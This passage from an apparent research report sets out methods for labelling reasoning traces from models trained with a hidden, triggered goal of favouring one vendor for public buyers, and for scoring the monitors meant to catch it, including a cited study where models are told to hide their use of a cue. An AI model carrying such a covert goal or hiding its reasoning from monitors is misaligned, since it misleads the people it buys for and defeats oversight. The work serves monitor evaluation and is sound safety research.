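### Setting the goal against the task

A simpler remedy for trace B is to edit the prompt so that the goal and the task favour different vendors. The tester raises Norvane's price in steps and reruns each version with both buyers. The rates of choosing Norvane might be:

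| Norvane's price | Agency | Retail chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% below the cheapest rival (trace B's prompt) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Equal to the cheapest rival | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 10% above | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 30% above | 0.45 | 0.00 |

When Norvane costs 10% more, the attributable share is 94%, compared with 33% on the original prompt. The organism's preference is clearly strong enough to outweigh a moderate price difference.

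But these results come from different prompts. Applying them to trace B assumes that the goal operates in the same way when Norvane is cheapest, which may be false. An organism might respond to an expensive Norvane bid by searching for a justification to choose it, and find one in the public buyer. A cheap bid needs no such justification, so the goal may never become active. It would then be like the bodyguard's antidote, which had no effect but would have had one in other circumstances.

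The opposite error is also possible. A weak goal might only break ties. It would then have no effect once Norvane was 10% more expensive, but it could still have contributed to trace B. Changing the price in small steps makes both errors easier to spot than one large change does. If the agency's effect stays strong down to equal prices, it would be surprising if the goal became inactive as soon as Norvane was slightly cheaper.

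The tester can also keep trace B's opening, up to the first mention of price, and have the model continue from there under the edited prices. If the model chooses Norvane more often in these continuations than in fresh runs on the same edited prompt, the opening was already making that choice more likely. This is still evidence about the opening's effect under the edited prices, not the original ones.

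Editing the bids is little help with trace C, where the goal and the task already conflict.

### Grading the outcome

A yes-or-no score discards any influence too weak to change the choice of vendor. Lewis's later theory of causation suggests an alternative, in which one event influences another if changes to the first alter whether, when or how the second happens (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

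The tester could compare the length of Norvane's contract, but only runs that choose Norvane have one. The retail runs that choose Norvane may be unusual, so comparing their contract lengths with those from the agency runs could mislead. A measure that every run produces is better. Suppose the assistant's memo rates each bid out of 10. On trace B's prompt, Norvane might beat its best rival by an average of 4 points for the agency and 1 point for the retail chain, which would reveal an effect even in runs where the vendor stays the same.

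Ratings also give the tester something to measure in trace C. If Norvane scored 7 and the winner 8 in that memo, but Norvane never scored above 4 in 30 runs for the retail chain, the agency probably raised Norvane's rating, though not enough to win it the contract. The tester would need a control model to show that the goal training was responsible. If the original prompt didn't ask for ratings, adding the request creates yet another prompt, and rating the companies may change how the organism reasons.

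The main objection to Lewis's theory, that it counts trivial influences as causes, also applies here. A poison may kill more slowly on a full stomach, so dinner influences the death, but few people would call dinner a cause of it. Similarly, with enough runs, nearly any edit will shift the average rating slightly. Anyone who uses a graded outcome has to assume that the shift reflects the goal and not an incidental response to wording or to public buyers. Placebo edits and a control model can test that assumption.

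### Scoring the reasoning separately

For trace C, the most direct evidence is in the reasoning. Bürger and colleagues used a language model to label each trace by whether it left an attribute out, mentioned it without using it, or used it in the reasoning. The middle category is necessary because models often restate every fact about a patient before they start reasoning. Across 498 cases, these labels matched human ones 93% to 95% of the time, depending on the task.

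A tester could ask a judge whether each trace uses the buyer's public status as an argument for Norvane, whichever vendor it picks. Suppose the organism does this in 24 of 30 runs on the prompt that traces A and C share, and the control does it in 2 of 30. Taken at face value, these rates imply that the goal training caused the argument in at least 92% of the organism's traces that contain it. If trace C contains the argument, that is good evidence that the goal was active in it, even though the organism did not pick Norvane.

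The retail chain is a poor comparison here because a model organism buying for it cannot base an argument on the buyer being public. The untriggered rate would therefore be close to zero whatever the organism had learned in training.

This remedy assumes that the written argument contributed to the reasoning and wasn't a passing remark. A trace that doesn't mention the goal is even harder to interpret. In the thyroid experiment, on the cases that met the researchers' criteria, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses and the thyroxine query influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never openly used either.

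If the organism puts off acting on the goal, the argument may appear without changing the immediate action. The tester can then extend the run to the next order or the contract renewal and score that choice. This assumes the simulated later order resembles the one the organism would have faced.

### Key factors as an alternative to dependence

For trace B, Bürger and colleagues would instead ask whether the agency was among the key factors that influenced how the organism computed its answer. Their key-influence rate is the share of target actions for which this is true.

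In one of their examples, a model always reaches the right diagnosis when it has a certain laboratory value and reaches it half the time without that value, so the attributable share is 50%. But the model may have relied on the value every time it was available, in which case the key-influence rate is 100%, or it may have ignored it half the time. Separate runs can't distinguish these two cases. Similarly, the agency could have been a key factor in all of the Norvane choices on trace B's prompt, even though at most 44% of them depended on it.

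The definitions can also disagree in the other direction:

| Situation | Does the choice of vendor depend on the agency? | Is the agency a key factor in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Norvane is cheapest, and the goal also contributes heavily | Not if price alone would have been enough | Yes |
| Two bids are almost equal, and a slight preference tips the choice | Yes | Arguably not |
| The organism considers Norvane for the agency, then rejects it on price | No, if a retail run would reject it too | Probably not |
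| The agency changes only the length of the contract | No | No |

For someone building a monitor, the key-factor definition works better in the first row. A monitor that detects the goal in trace B is working correctly, and it would be odd to count the detection as an error because Norvane happened to be cheap. Neither definition captures trace C, where the goal can shape the reasoning without being a key factor in the final choice.

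The weakness of the key-factor definition is that it's hard to measure whether an attribute meets it. Bürger and colleagues concede that the key-influence rate can't be observed directly and that "key" is underspecified. They therefore assume that an attribute is a key factor whenever it systematically pushes the model towards the target answer and its total effect isn't vanishingly small. Under that assumption, the attributable share is a lower bound on the key-influence rate. Their 8-point threshold is partly meant to screen out attributes that change the answer only when the decision is close, but they acknowledge that such attributes could still pass it.

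Testing for dependence doesn't require that assumption, and it can produce negative results. If the organism chose Norvane in every run, with or without the agency, none of those choices would depend on the agency. The key-influence rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%. Bürger and colleagues therefore don't report how often their judge correctly identifies an attribute as uninfluential, and they note that a model could get a perfect score by calling every attribute influential. Even a run that ends in another answer can't safely be counted as a negative, because the attribute may have pushed the model towards that answer.

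## Budgeting the compute

Some checks on a single trace need over a thousand times as much compute as others. Rerunning a prompt four times generates about 16,000 tokens, while sampling 100 continuations from every sentence of one trace generates about 20 million.

Generated tokens account for only part of the compute. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a budget for exploring partial traces may instead count judge calls or elapsed time. For a text-only task, the tokens the model generates, the tokens it reads and the number of scorer calls account for most of the compute. Reading usually takes less compute time per token because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to write one token at a time.

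### A formula for each check

Let P be the prompt length and T the trace length, both in tokens. The tester runs a whole prompt n times, or generates m continuations at each of k cuts.

| Check | Tokens generated | Tokens read | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the prompt with the trigger changed | n × T | n × P | n |
| Running the control model | n × T | n × P | n |
| Resampling from inside the trace | m × k × T/2 | m × k × (P + T/2) | m × k |
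| Rescoring the recorded words under c conditions | 0 | c × (P + T) | 0 |

In the third row, we assume that the cuts are evenly spread, so that on average half of the trace remains to be written, and that continuations are about as long as the text they replace. Replaying a trace with recovered noise requires one scoring pass plus one generated trace per replay. The resilience procedure needs another continuation every time the removed idea returns.

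Real runs vary in length, so a budget should allow for long ones. Zhou and colleagues capped each run in the CREDIT study at 8,192 tokens, so four reruns could take nearly 33,000. Their rule also requires the judge to decide five times whether answers match, instead of four, because it also compares the original answer with the suggestion.

### The bill for one trace

The example trace has 4,000 tokens in 100 sentences and follows a 2,000-token prompt. Prices come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, a convenient source because the company sells both fine-tuning and sampling of open models. On 13 November 2026, the page listed Qwen3.8-27B at $5.595 per million generated tokens and $0.6975 per million tokens read. The last column uses these prices and excludes the cost of the scorer.

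| Check | Tokens generated | Tokens read | Scorer calls | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trigger-swap reruns | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4 | $0.10 |
| 30 trigger-swap reruns | 120,000 | 60,000 | 30 | $0.71 |
| 30 control runs | 120,000 | 60,000 | 30 | $0.71 |
| 20 continuations at each of 8 points | 320,000 | 640,000 | 160 | $2.24 |
| 100 continuations at every sentence | 20 million | 40 million | 10,000 | $140 |
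| Scoring under two conditions | 0 | 12,000 | 0 | $0.01 |

The most expensive check would cost about $20 on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Scoring the runs with a few lines of code would add almost nothing to the cost. A judge model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 50 for each run would add about a tenth of a cent per run at the larger model's prices, or $10 for 10,000 runs.

The reruns in the table measure only the untriggered rate. If the tester has no other runs of the original prompt, measuring the triggered rate takes another 120,000 tokens. The table also leaves out transplants. Continuing the same eight prefixes with the retail chain in the prompt takes another 320,000 tokens, and so does continuing them with the control model.

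The base model is already available as a control from the same provider, but a matched control has to be trained. With 5,000 examples of 2,500 tokens each, one pass through the data would cost about $51 at the listed training price of $4.103 per million tokens. That is far more than the 30 runs cost, but the developer pays it only once per organism. A tester who rents hardware instead also needs memory for the second model, unless the organism and the control are adapters on the same base model.

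Published studies have used the compute-intensive version. Bogdan and colleagues drew 100 continuations per sentence for 20 traces that averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. By the formula, that takes roughly 30 million generated tokens per trace and 600 million in all. Macar and colleagues say the compute required is the main limitation of resampling and consider it better suited to offline analysis than to real-time monitoring.

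### Fifty traces from the same prompt

All the traces from one prompt can share its trigger-swap reruns and control runs, because those runs contain none of the recorded text. A continuation from a prefix begins with one trace's own words, which other traces don't share beyond perhaps an opening sentence. Fifty traces from one prompt would cost this much:

| Check | Tokens generated for all 50 | Tokens generated per trace |
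|---|---|---|
| 4 trigger-swap reruns | 16,000 | 320 |
| 30 trigger-swap reruns | 120,000 | 2,400 |
| 30 control runs | 120,000 | 2,400 |
| 20 continuations at each of 8 points | 16 million | 320,000 |
| 100 continuations at every sentence | 1 billion | 20 million |
| Scoring under two conditions | 0 | 0 (but 12,000 read) |

The reruns and control runs for all fifty traces together take fewer tokens than the eight-point check on one trace. Among the prefix checks, the traces can share only the cut before the first word, because it is a rerun of the prompt.

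The developer can calculate the triggered rate from existing runs if they kept every run that the prompt produced, including those that didn't end in Norvane. If they kept only the Norvane runs, they would need to sample new ones.

Collecting many traces per prompt reduces the compute needed for checking, but it leaves fewer situations for training a monitor. Fifty traces from fifty different prompts would need 6 million tokens for the 30 reruns of each prompt alone, which is still less than a third of the tokens needed to resample one trace at every sentence.

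Macar and colleagues spread their resampling across many traces in their résumé experiment. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, continued each trace only once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate each group's effect. For traces of the size used here, that would take about 100 million tokens, as many as five exhaustive checks. It would estimate the usual effect of remarks about public buyers, which may differ from the effect of the remark in one particular trace.

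### Reusing the computation for a shared prefix

When a model reads a token, it stores intermediate results that later tokens draw on. These results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a server can reuse them whenever another request starts with the same text, which is called prefix caching. It suits resampling well because the prefixes overlap. The 160 continuations from eight cuts involve reading 640,000 tokens, but all the prefixes come from the same 6,000 tokens of prompt and trace.

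Thinking Machines charges a fifth of the usual reading price for cached tokens. That would cut the reading cost of the exhaustive check by 80% but the total by only 16%, from about $140 to $117, because caching doesn't lower the price of the 20 million tokens the model still has to write.

Caching also saves computation only when the earlier tokens match exactly. Replacing the agency in the prompt changes the stored results for every token after it, including the whole transplanted trace, so the server must reprocess them. The control model needs its own cache because its weights differ. The server cannot store results indefinitely, since they take up memory on a particular machine. Reflection AI keeps every turn of an agent run on the same part of its serving system so that the run's cache stays available.

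Running traces in batches can also save time on rented hardware. A graphics processor that generates one trace spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and it can use each load to advance many traces at once. A batch of 30 runs can therefore take far less than 30 times as long as one run, until the memory for their stored results fills up. Thinking Machines makes batches easy to submit by letting a customer request many samples of a prompt in one call, but batching doesn't reduce the number of tokens, and the price list shows no separate discount for it.

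### Shorter continuations and fewer cuts

Limiting the length of each continuation reduces the number of tokens generated. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (Chu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares an immediate answer to a maths problem with the answers after four fixed-length continuations from the same prefix. At 256 tokens each, the 160 continuations in the eight-point check would take about 41,000 tokens instead of 320,000, plus the tokens for the final answers.

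But the tester would then have to force an answer before the reasoning had finished. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, 256 more tokens turned a wrong answer into a right one in 26.6% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so stopping early can change the outcome being measured. They also count the compute used to produce every signal that guides how compute is allocated. This practice is worth copying because a search that appears to use little compute may have needed many trial runs.

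Skipping cuts at the end of the trace, after the choice has settled, saves relatively little compute because continuations from late cuts are short. If the organism has settled on Norvane by sentence 60 of a 100-sentence trace, skipping the cuts before each of the last 40 sentences removes 40% of the cuts but only 16% of the generated tokens.

### Searching by halves

If the curve contains a single jump, a tester can find it without cutting at every sentence. Suppose a different trace of 100 sentences, transplanted to the retail-chain prompt, has a Norvane rate near 0 at the start and near 1 at the end. The tester cuts it in the middle and draws 50 continuations. If most of them choose a rival, the jump must come later, and if most choose Norvane, it must come earlier. The tester then halves the remaining stretch and repeats:

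| Cut after sentence | Norvane choices in 50 | The jump lies between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 50 and 100 |
| 75 | 44 | 50 and 75 |
| 62 | 3 | 62 and 75 |
| 68 | 43 | 62 and 68 |
| 65 | 42 | 62 and 65 |
| 63 | 41 | 62 and 63 |

Identifying sentence 63 takes six cuts and about 434,000 generated tokens. Drawing 50 continuations at every sentence would take about 10 million. Measuring the jump without selection bias would add 300,000 tokens, for 100 fresh continuations on each side of the sentence.

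The search assumes that the curve rises only once. If the rate had reached 0.8 at sentence 20 and dropped back to 0.1 at sentence 40, the tester would still have searched the second half after the cut at 50 and missed the earlier rise. Bogdan and colleagues' curves for maths problems do contain significant spikes and dips.

If the rate rises gradually, the search will still return a sentence where it passes 50%, even if that sentence raised it by only two points. Macar and colleagues found mostly gradual rises in their hint transplants, so this problem may be common. In trace A's transplant, the search would return "Norvane has the longest record" and miss the more informative sentence about experience just before it.

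The search also can't recover after picking the wrong half. If the true rate of choosing Norvane at a cut is 0.4, there is about a 6% chance that more than half of 50 continuations will choose it, and about a 13% chance with 20 continuations. Starting with eight evenly spaced cuts and then halving only the stretch with the largest rise takes more compute, but it guards against some of these errors.

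*BRIAR* (2026), a method for choosing where to branch during training, allocates samples by uncertainty instead. It draws a few continuations from the start and stops if they all agree. Otherwise, it branches next from the point where the outcome is closest to even, with a bonus for points that have few samples. In a trace check, this rule could use most of its samples on a long stretch where the probability stays at 0.5 and no sentence matters. Agreement among the first few continuations is also too weak to serve as evidence, since four can easily agree by chance.

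### Stopping early with a sequential test

For some prompts, a few runs are enough to estimate the untriggered rate. A sequential test lets testers stop at that point while still controlling the error rate, as long as they fix the stopping rule beforehand. The standard version is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

Suppose the tester wants to distinguish an untriggered rate of 5% from one of 30%, and will accept about a 5% chance of error in either case. After each run, the tester updates a running total:

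- A Norvane choice adds ln(0.30 / 0.05), or 1.79, because it is six times as likely at the higher rate.
- Any other result adds ln(0.70 / 0.95), or −0.31.
- At +2.94, which is ln(0.95 / 0.05), the tester stops and accepts the higher rate. At −2.94, the tester stops and accepts the lower one.

On some third prompt, the test might go like this:

| Run | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival | −0.31 |
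| 2 | Rival | −0.61 |
| 3 | Rival | −0.92 |
| 4 | Norvane | 0.88 |
| 10 | Rival (as in runs 5 to 9) | −0.96 |
| 16 | Rival (as in runs 11 to 15) | −2.79 |
| 17 | Rival | −3.09 |

The test ends at run 17 and accepts the 5% rate, after generating 68,000 tokens instead of the 120,000 needed for 30 runs. On trace A's prompt, where no untriggered run chooses Norvane, it would end at run 10. On trace B's prompt, it could end at run 3 if two of the first three runs chose Norvane. The test takes about 14 runs on average when the true rate is 5% and 10 when it is 30%.

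Part of that saving comes from testing a weaker claim. Ten clean runs are good evidence against a rate of 30%, but not against one of 15%. To support a claim as strong as the one from 30 clean runs, the tester could set the two rates at 1% and 10%. A clean prompt would then need 31 runs, so stopping early would save nothing. Trace B's prompt would still usually fail at its second Norvane choice, after 3.3 runs on average. A sequential test with a demanding standard therefore saves compute mainly on prompts that the developer will discard.

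The verdict is a choice between two rates, not an estimate of either. If the true rate lies between them, either verdict is possible, and reaching one occasionally takes many runs. The plan should therefore set a maximum number of runs, after which the prompt counts as undecided.

Sequential testing also conflicts with batching. If the tester launches ten runs at once and the third result is enough to stop the test, the other seven runs may already have used their compute. The tester should enter the results in the order the runs started, not the order they finished. Otherwise short runs would count first, and the model may favour one vendor more often in short runs than in long ones.

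### When the run is an agent task

An agent alternates between writing and using tools, and at each step it reads everything that has happened so far. Suppose it takes s steps, each of which adds g generated tokens and o tokens of tool output to its history. Over the whole run, it reads

s × P + (g + o) × s × (s − 1) / 2 tokens.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With a 2,000-token prompt and 50 steps that each add 200 generated tokens and 1,000 tokens of tool output, the agent generates only 10,000 tokens but reads about 1.57 million. At the prices above, 30 such runs would cost about $35 without caching. Keeping all the earlier history in the cache would reduce that to $9, whereas caching barely changed the cost of a single long trace.

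Those figures don't include the test environment. Every run needs a fresh copy of the files, accounts and simulated vendors, because an order left over from one run could change the model's choices in the next one. If each of a run's 50 tool calls takes 10 seconds, 30 runs will occupy the test environments for more than four hours in total.

Reflection AI describes such overhead in a far larger project, a training campaign that produced over 100 million runs. Each run had its own disposable environment, and fetching the software for it took time, bandwidth and disk space. The company spread these environments over more than 20 clusters. Its serving system kept memory reserved for an agent while a tool was running, so slow tools tied up capacity even when the model was generating nothing. When a server failure interrupted a run, it restarted from the original prompt. A tester with 30 runs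 needs far less hardware but will still lose time to waiting and restarts.

Resampling from the middle of an agent's run is harder, because the environment has to return to its state at the cut. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent by restoring its working environment at up to four points in each run, sampling a different action and letting the agent finish. These branches took 133 of the 321 GPU-hours (41%) in their main training run.

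Li and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying. Under a fixed budget, agents trained with the branches solved 36.2% of a set of coding problems, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. The figure fell to 34.8% when the overhead was doubled and to 33.2% when it was quadrupled, which eliminated the advantage. They did only one training run per setting, and they were trying to improve agents, not detect goals.

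They used three reruns to filter out tasks whose environments behaved inconsistently. A purchasing agent could fail such a filter if it works with live prices or emails real vendors, since restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend an email. In those cases the vendors have to be simulated. Li and colleagues warn that running more continuations doesn't remove a systematic error in restoring the environment.

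There can be far fewer cuts than sentences. Li and colleagues branch only where the agent was uncertain about its next action, and they give more weight to actions that change files than to those that read them. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent would be to cut just before it shortlists vendors, requests a quote or places the order. If continuations from those three points averaged 25 more steps, running 20 from each would still take 1,500 tool calls, or about four hours of tool time.

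## Turning the results into a label

After running the checks, a developer gives each trace in the dataset one of three labels. "Active" means that the goal very probably helped produce the trace. "Not shown to be active" means that the checks left almost nothing for the goal to explain. "Unresolved" covers everything else, including traces where the trigger or the goal training clearly matters on that prompt but may not have mattered in that run. There is no "inactive" label, because a goal can contribute to a choice that the organism would have made anyway.

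### An order of work

The written plan needs two thresholds. Suppose a trace is labeled "active" if at least 80% of the Norvane choices on its prompt depend on the goal training, and "not shown to be active" if at most 10% can. For the 80% test, the tester uses the 95% upper limit on the comparison rate, so that a rate that is low by chance doesn't lead to an "active" label. The 10% test can use the measured rates, because "not shown to be active" is not a claim about the goal.

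1. **Rerun the prompt with and without the trigger, 30 times each.** This step sorts prompts but doesn't yet label any traces. If at least 80% of the Norvane choices depend on the trigger, an ordinary assistant might still respond to it in the same way. If the share is lower, the goal may have leaked. Either way, the tester goes on to the control.
2. **Run the control model 30 times on the triggered prompt.** If at least 80% of the choices depend on the goal training, every trace from that prompt that ends in Norvane is active. If at most 10% can, none of them is shown to be active. The tester stops in both cases.
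3. **Resample from prefixes, but only for traces still in doubt.** The tester removes the trigger and has both models continue the trace's opening, up to the point where it starts to argue for a vendor. If the organism's rate of choosing Norvane climbs at least 30 points above its untriggered rate and the control's rate hardly moves, the trace is active. Otherwise it stays unresolved.

The prefix check comes last because it must be run separately for each trace, while all the traces from a prompt can share the whole-prompt runs. The trigger swap comes before the control because it needs only the organism. If the trigger is a meaningless string, an ordinary assistant has no reason to react to it, so the tester can run the control on only a sample of prompts. If the trigger is a government buyer, the tester needs to run the control on every prompt, because purchasing rules could affect any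 of them.

The second step assumes that the organism handles ordinary bids as well as the control does. Otherwise, damage from fine-tuning could be mistaken for the goal. The third rule is the least secure. With 20 continuations per cut, 30 points is roughly the smallest rise that can be distinguished from noise, so the rise should be confirmed with fresh continuations. Text from any run that ended in Norvane also tends to produce continuations that end in Norvane, so the rule requires the control's rate to stay level.

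### Which results support which label

"Opening" here means the trace up to its first argument for a vendor.

| Norvane with the trigger removed | Norvane from the control | Organism continues the opening with the trigger removed | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Rare | Often Norvane | Active | The goal training explains the choice, and the opening carries its influence |
| Rare | Rare | Rarely Norvane | Active | The goal training explains the choice, but the opening contributes little |
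| Rare | As common as from the organism | Either | Not shown to be active | An ordinary assistant reacts to the trigger too |
| Common | Rare | Either | Active | The goal has leaked beyond its trigger |
| Almost always | Almost always | Either | Not shown to be active | Any assistant would probably choose Norvane |
| In between | In between | Norvane becomes much more common, but not with the control | Active | The opening steers only the model with the goal |
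| In between | In between | No large rise, or the control follows too | Unresolved | Some choices on this prompt depend on the goal, but perhaps not this one |

Traces in the first two rows get the same label but are useful for different things. If the opening contributes little and the later text doesn't mention public buyers either, the text gives a monitor almost no evidence of the goal. The trace still belongs in a test set, because failing to detect an active goal is a miss even when the text shows no sign of it. In a training set, it could teach the monitor to rely on something else, such as the buyer's name. The developer can treat the two uses differently by recording in a separate column whether the text carried the goal's influence.

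### The verdicts on the three traces

**Trace A is active.** None of the 30 retail-chain runs chose Norvane, so at least 89% of the Norvane choices on this prompt depend on the trigger. The control chose it once in 30 runs, so at least 83% depend on the goal training. The second step is therefore enough to label the trace active, although that label could be wrong for up to 17% of such traces. The transplant wasn't needed for the label, but it shows that trace A is a good training example, because the sentence about experience made Norvane more likely even with the retail chain in the prompt.

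**Trace B is unresolved.** Between 33% and 44% of the Norvane choices on its prompt depend on the trigger, and between 37% and 48% depend on the goal training. More runs would narrow those ranges but wouldn't bring either near 80% or 10%. Suppose that in the third step both models choose Norvane about 60% of the time until the trace says that Norvane's bid is the lowest, and 90% of the time after that. The price argument would then persuade both models, so it wouldn't be evidence of the goal. The organism did favour Norvane for agencies when the tester made its bid 10% more expensive than the cheapest rival. That makes it more plausible that the goal contributed to trace B, but the developer still can't label this run with confidence.

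**Trace C is unresolved, but 60 more control runs could change its label to "active".** The trace ends by choosing a rival, so the rates of choosing Norvane don't apply to it. Its label has to depend on the argument that public buyers are better off with Norvane, which appeared in 24 of 30 organism runs and 2 of 30 control runs on the same prompt. If trace C makes that argument and then rejects Norvane on price, the measured rates imply that at least 92% of such arguments depend on the goal training. Using the upper limit on the control's rate lowers that figure to 76%, just short of the standard. If the argument appeared in four of 60 fresh control runs, the figure based on the upper limit would be 82%, and the label would become "active", with a note that the trace chose a rival. If trace C only lists Norvane among the bidders, more control runs won't resolve its label.

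### Hard labels, probabilities and discarded traces

The developer could give trace B a hard label anyway, but either label would be wrong for many of the 27 Norvane traces from its prompt. To avoid claiming too much, the developer can instead give each of the 27 traces a probability label, such as 1/3, and train the monitor's output towards that value.

A monitor can learn from probability labels that trace A's prompt produces more goal-driven choices than trace B's, but not how to tell apart two traces from the same prompt. The labels also penalise a monitor that can tell them apart. Suppose exactly 9 of the 27 traces depended on the trigger. A monitor that gave those nine a score of 1 and the rest 0 would have an average squared error of 0.22 against labels of 1/3, while one that ignored the text and gave every trace 1/3 would have an error of zero.

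The value also describes dependence, and it is known only as a range. Judging by the control, the probability that the goal was active in trace B is at least 37% and could be as high as 100%, so a developer who uses 0.37 as the training label may be badly understating it.

Discarding trace B gives the cleanest labels, which is useful for a training set. In a test set, it can make the monitor look better than it is, because traces that are hard to label are often also hard to monitor. If the Norvane bid is poor, the organism may write about public buyers, but if the bid is good, it can argue from price, and the trace then contains nothing unusual for the monitor to detect.

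Suppose a monitor performs as follows, with equal numbers of clear and doubtful traces:

| Traces | Goal-driven traces caught | Ordinary traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 2% |
| Doubtful | 40% | 20% |
| All | 65% | 11% |

A test that discards the doubtful traces yields only the first row. *OwlSight* scores monitors by multiplying the share of positives they flag by the share of negatives they don't flag. On that measure, this monitor would score 0.88 on the clear traces and 0.58 on all traces.

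The way researchers find positives can introduce a similar bias. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 labelled transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. To find runs in which a model had cheated, METR looked for anomalous scores and searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", then reviewed each candidate by hand. A run that contains those words is probably easier for a monitor to catch than one in which the model cheats without using them. METR warns that its sampling makes the frequency of positives a poor guide to how common the behaviour is. It also says that strong results on MALT are neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

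Discarding traces doesn't always inflate the monitor's score. On a prompt where the trigger has no effect, there are no trigger-caused choices to catch, and keeping such prompts created the false decline in OpenAI's sandbagging results. For all other discarded traces, the developer should report how many there were and how often the monitor flagged them. Guan and colleagues publish no score for an intervention test if fewer than 10% of its problems qualify, and 10% is a sensible minimum for a purchasing dataset too.

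### What wrong labels do to the score

Keeping uncertain labels can also distort a monitor's measured false alarm rate. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes to be benign but hasn't checked, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. Suppose that all of these errors are missed misbehaviour, and that a monitor catches 85% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of benign runs. Among 1,000 presumed benign runs, it would correctly flag 51 of the 60 bad ones and wrongly flag 47 of the other 940. All 98 would be counted as false alarms, giving a measured rate of 9.8%, almost twice the true 5%. METR avoids this by reporting monitor results only on the runs that people reviewed.

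Wrong "active" labels make a good monitor seem to miss real cases. If a fifth of these labels are wrong, a perfect monitor will flag only 80% of the traces labeled active, while a monitor that flags every trace will score 100%. A separate test on ordinary traces would show that the second monitor flags too much, but not whether a monitor that scored 80% had missed a fifth of the real cases or made no mistakes.

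### Bounds on what the monitor catches

Fu and colleagues deal with this without labelling individual runs. They ask how often a monitor flags the target actions that depended on the trigger. On a single prompt, the tester can observe T, the share that the monitor flags out of all triggered runs ending in the target action.

Let π be the unknown share of those runs that depended on the trigger. Let d be the monitor's detection rate on them and e its rate of flagging the others. Then

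T = π × d + (1 − π) × e.

If the monitor never flags the others, e is 0 and d = T / π, the highest value it can have. If the monitor flags all of them, e is 1 and d = (T + π − 1) / π, the lowest. The tester doesn't know π, but the rates with and without the trigger show that it is at least R, the attributable share. Both extremes are furthest apart when π equals R, and a detection rate has to lie between 0 and 1, so

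max(0, (T + R − 1) / R) ≤ d ≤ min(1, T / R).

If a prompt has p1 = 0.8 and p0 = 0.2, then R = 0.75, so at least 75 of 100 Norvane choices depended on the trigger. Suppose a monitor flags 70 of the 100. If all 70 flags fell on those 75 runs, the monitor caught 93% of them. If 25 of the flags fell on the other 25 runs, only 45 fell on the 75, and the monitor caught 60%.

On trace B's prompt, R is 1/3, so at least 30 of 90 Norvane choices depended on the trigger. A monitor with the same T of 0.7 flags 63 of the 90. It may have caught all 30, or it may have flagged the other 60 and caught only 3 of the 30 (10%). The share of trigger-dependent choices it caught could therefore be anywhere from 0.10 to 1 on this prompt, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 on the other prompt at the same T.

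Before it is cut off at 0 and 1, the range is (1 − R) / R wide, so its width is below 0.1 only when R exceeds about 0.91. When the target action never occurs without the trigger, R is 1 and the detection rate is T. The range does not include sampling error in the rates, which adds further uncertainty.

Fu and colleagues report that a research note by Guan, Xie and Baker of OpenAI, released on 20 October 2026, derives equivalent bounds. Fu and colleagues say they found theirs independently and had published code for the lower bound by 14 October. The agreement makes an algebraic error less likely, but the bounds still depend on the same assumptions as R.

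#### Why the upper bound isn't enough

The upper bound is the sensitivity measure that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Used alone, it can score a poor monitor far too highly. On trace B's prompt, a monitor that flagged a third of the Norvane choices at random would get a perfect score on the upper bound and zero on the lower bound. Guan and colleagues multiply the measure by a term that rewards not flagging ordinary runs, which lowers the score for careless flagging.

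Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, report the upper bound without that term. They studied ordinary models that pass each token through the same layers several times, which lets them compute more without writing more. Each question included a cue, such as the user's guess at the answer, and in some tests the prompt told the model to hide its use of the cue. With that instruction, the score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on logic questions fell from 77.9% to 41.8% when the number of passes rose from four to eight.

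Both figures are upper bounds, so the true detection rate might already have been low at four passes. The researchers also ran each test instance only four times, which adds uncertainty, and kept questions on which the cue had a positive measured effect. If the model succeeds in all four runs with the cue and three of four without it, R is 0.25. A monitor that flags a single run then scores 100%, although the lower bound is zero. If the cue does nothing and the model succeeds half the time, four runs with the cue and four without will still show a positive effect in about 36% of cases. To compare depths, the researchers kept only questions with a positive effect at four, six and eight passes, which should remove many of these chance effects.

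Reporting both bounds can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained three ordinary models in three ways to write reasoning that explains the role of a planted cue, then tested each version with three monitors. They multiplied each bound by the share of cued runs without the target answer that the monitor did not flag. Across the 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, the upper-bound score rose in all 27 and the lower-bound score in 26. Results on single tasks were less consistent. For one version of Qwen3.5-4B on logic questions, the upper-bound score rose by 12.45 points while the lower-bound score fell by 6.22.

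A change in how strongly the model responds to the trigger could cause such a split. Suppose R falls from 0.75 to 0.6 while T falls from 0.7 to 0.65. The upper bound then rises from 0.93 to 1, and the lower bound drops from 0.60 to 0.42. Someone who looked only at the upper bound would report an improvement, even though the monitor is flagging fewer of the target actions.

### The missing ground truth for a single run

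The bounds can be used to evaluate a monitor, but a label applies to one run, and these tests give no ground truth for single runs. The upper bound tests only whether a monitor flagged enough runs, not whether it flagged the right ones. This is a serious objection to the labels, because someone deciding whether to block a purchase needs to know about that particular purchase. Guan and colleagues accept that single runs lack ground truth, except where the base rate is zero.

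The best reply is that a strong enough claim about a group is also evidence about each member. If at least 89% of the Norvane choices on trace A's prompt depend on the trigger, then labelling all of them "dependent" is wrong at most 11% of the time, no matter which labels are wrong. Human labels also contain errors, and people use them once they know roughly how common the errors are.

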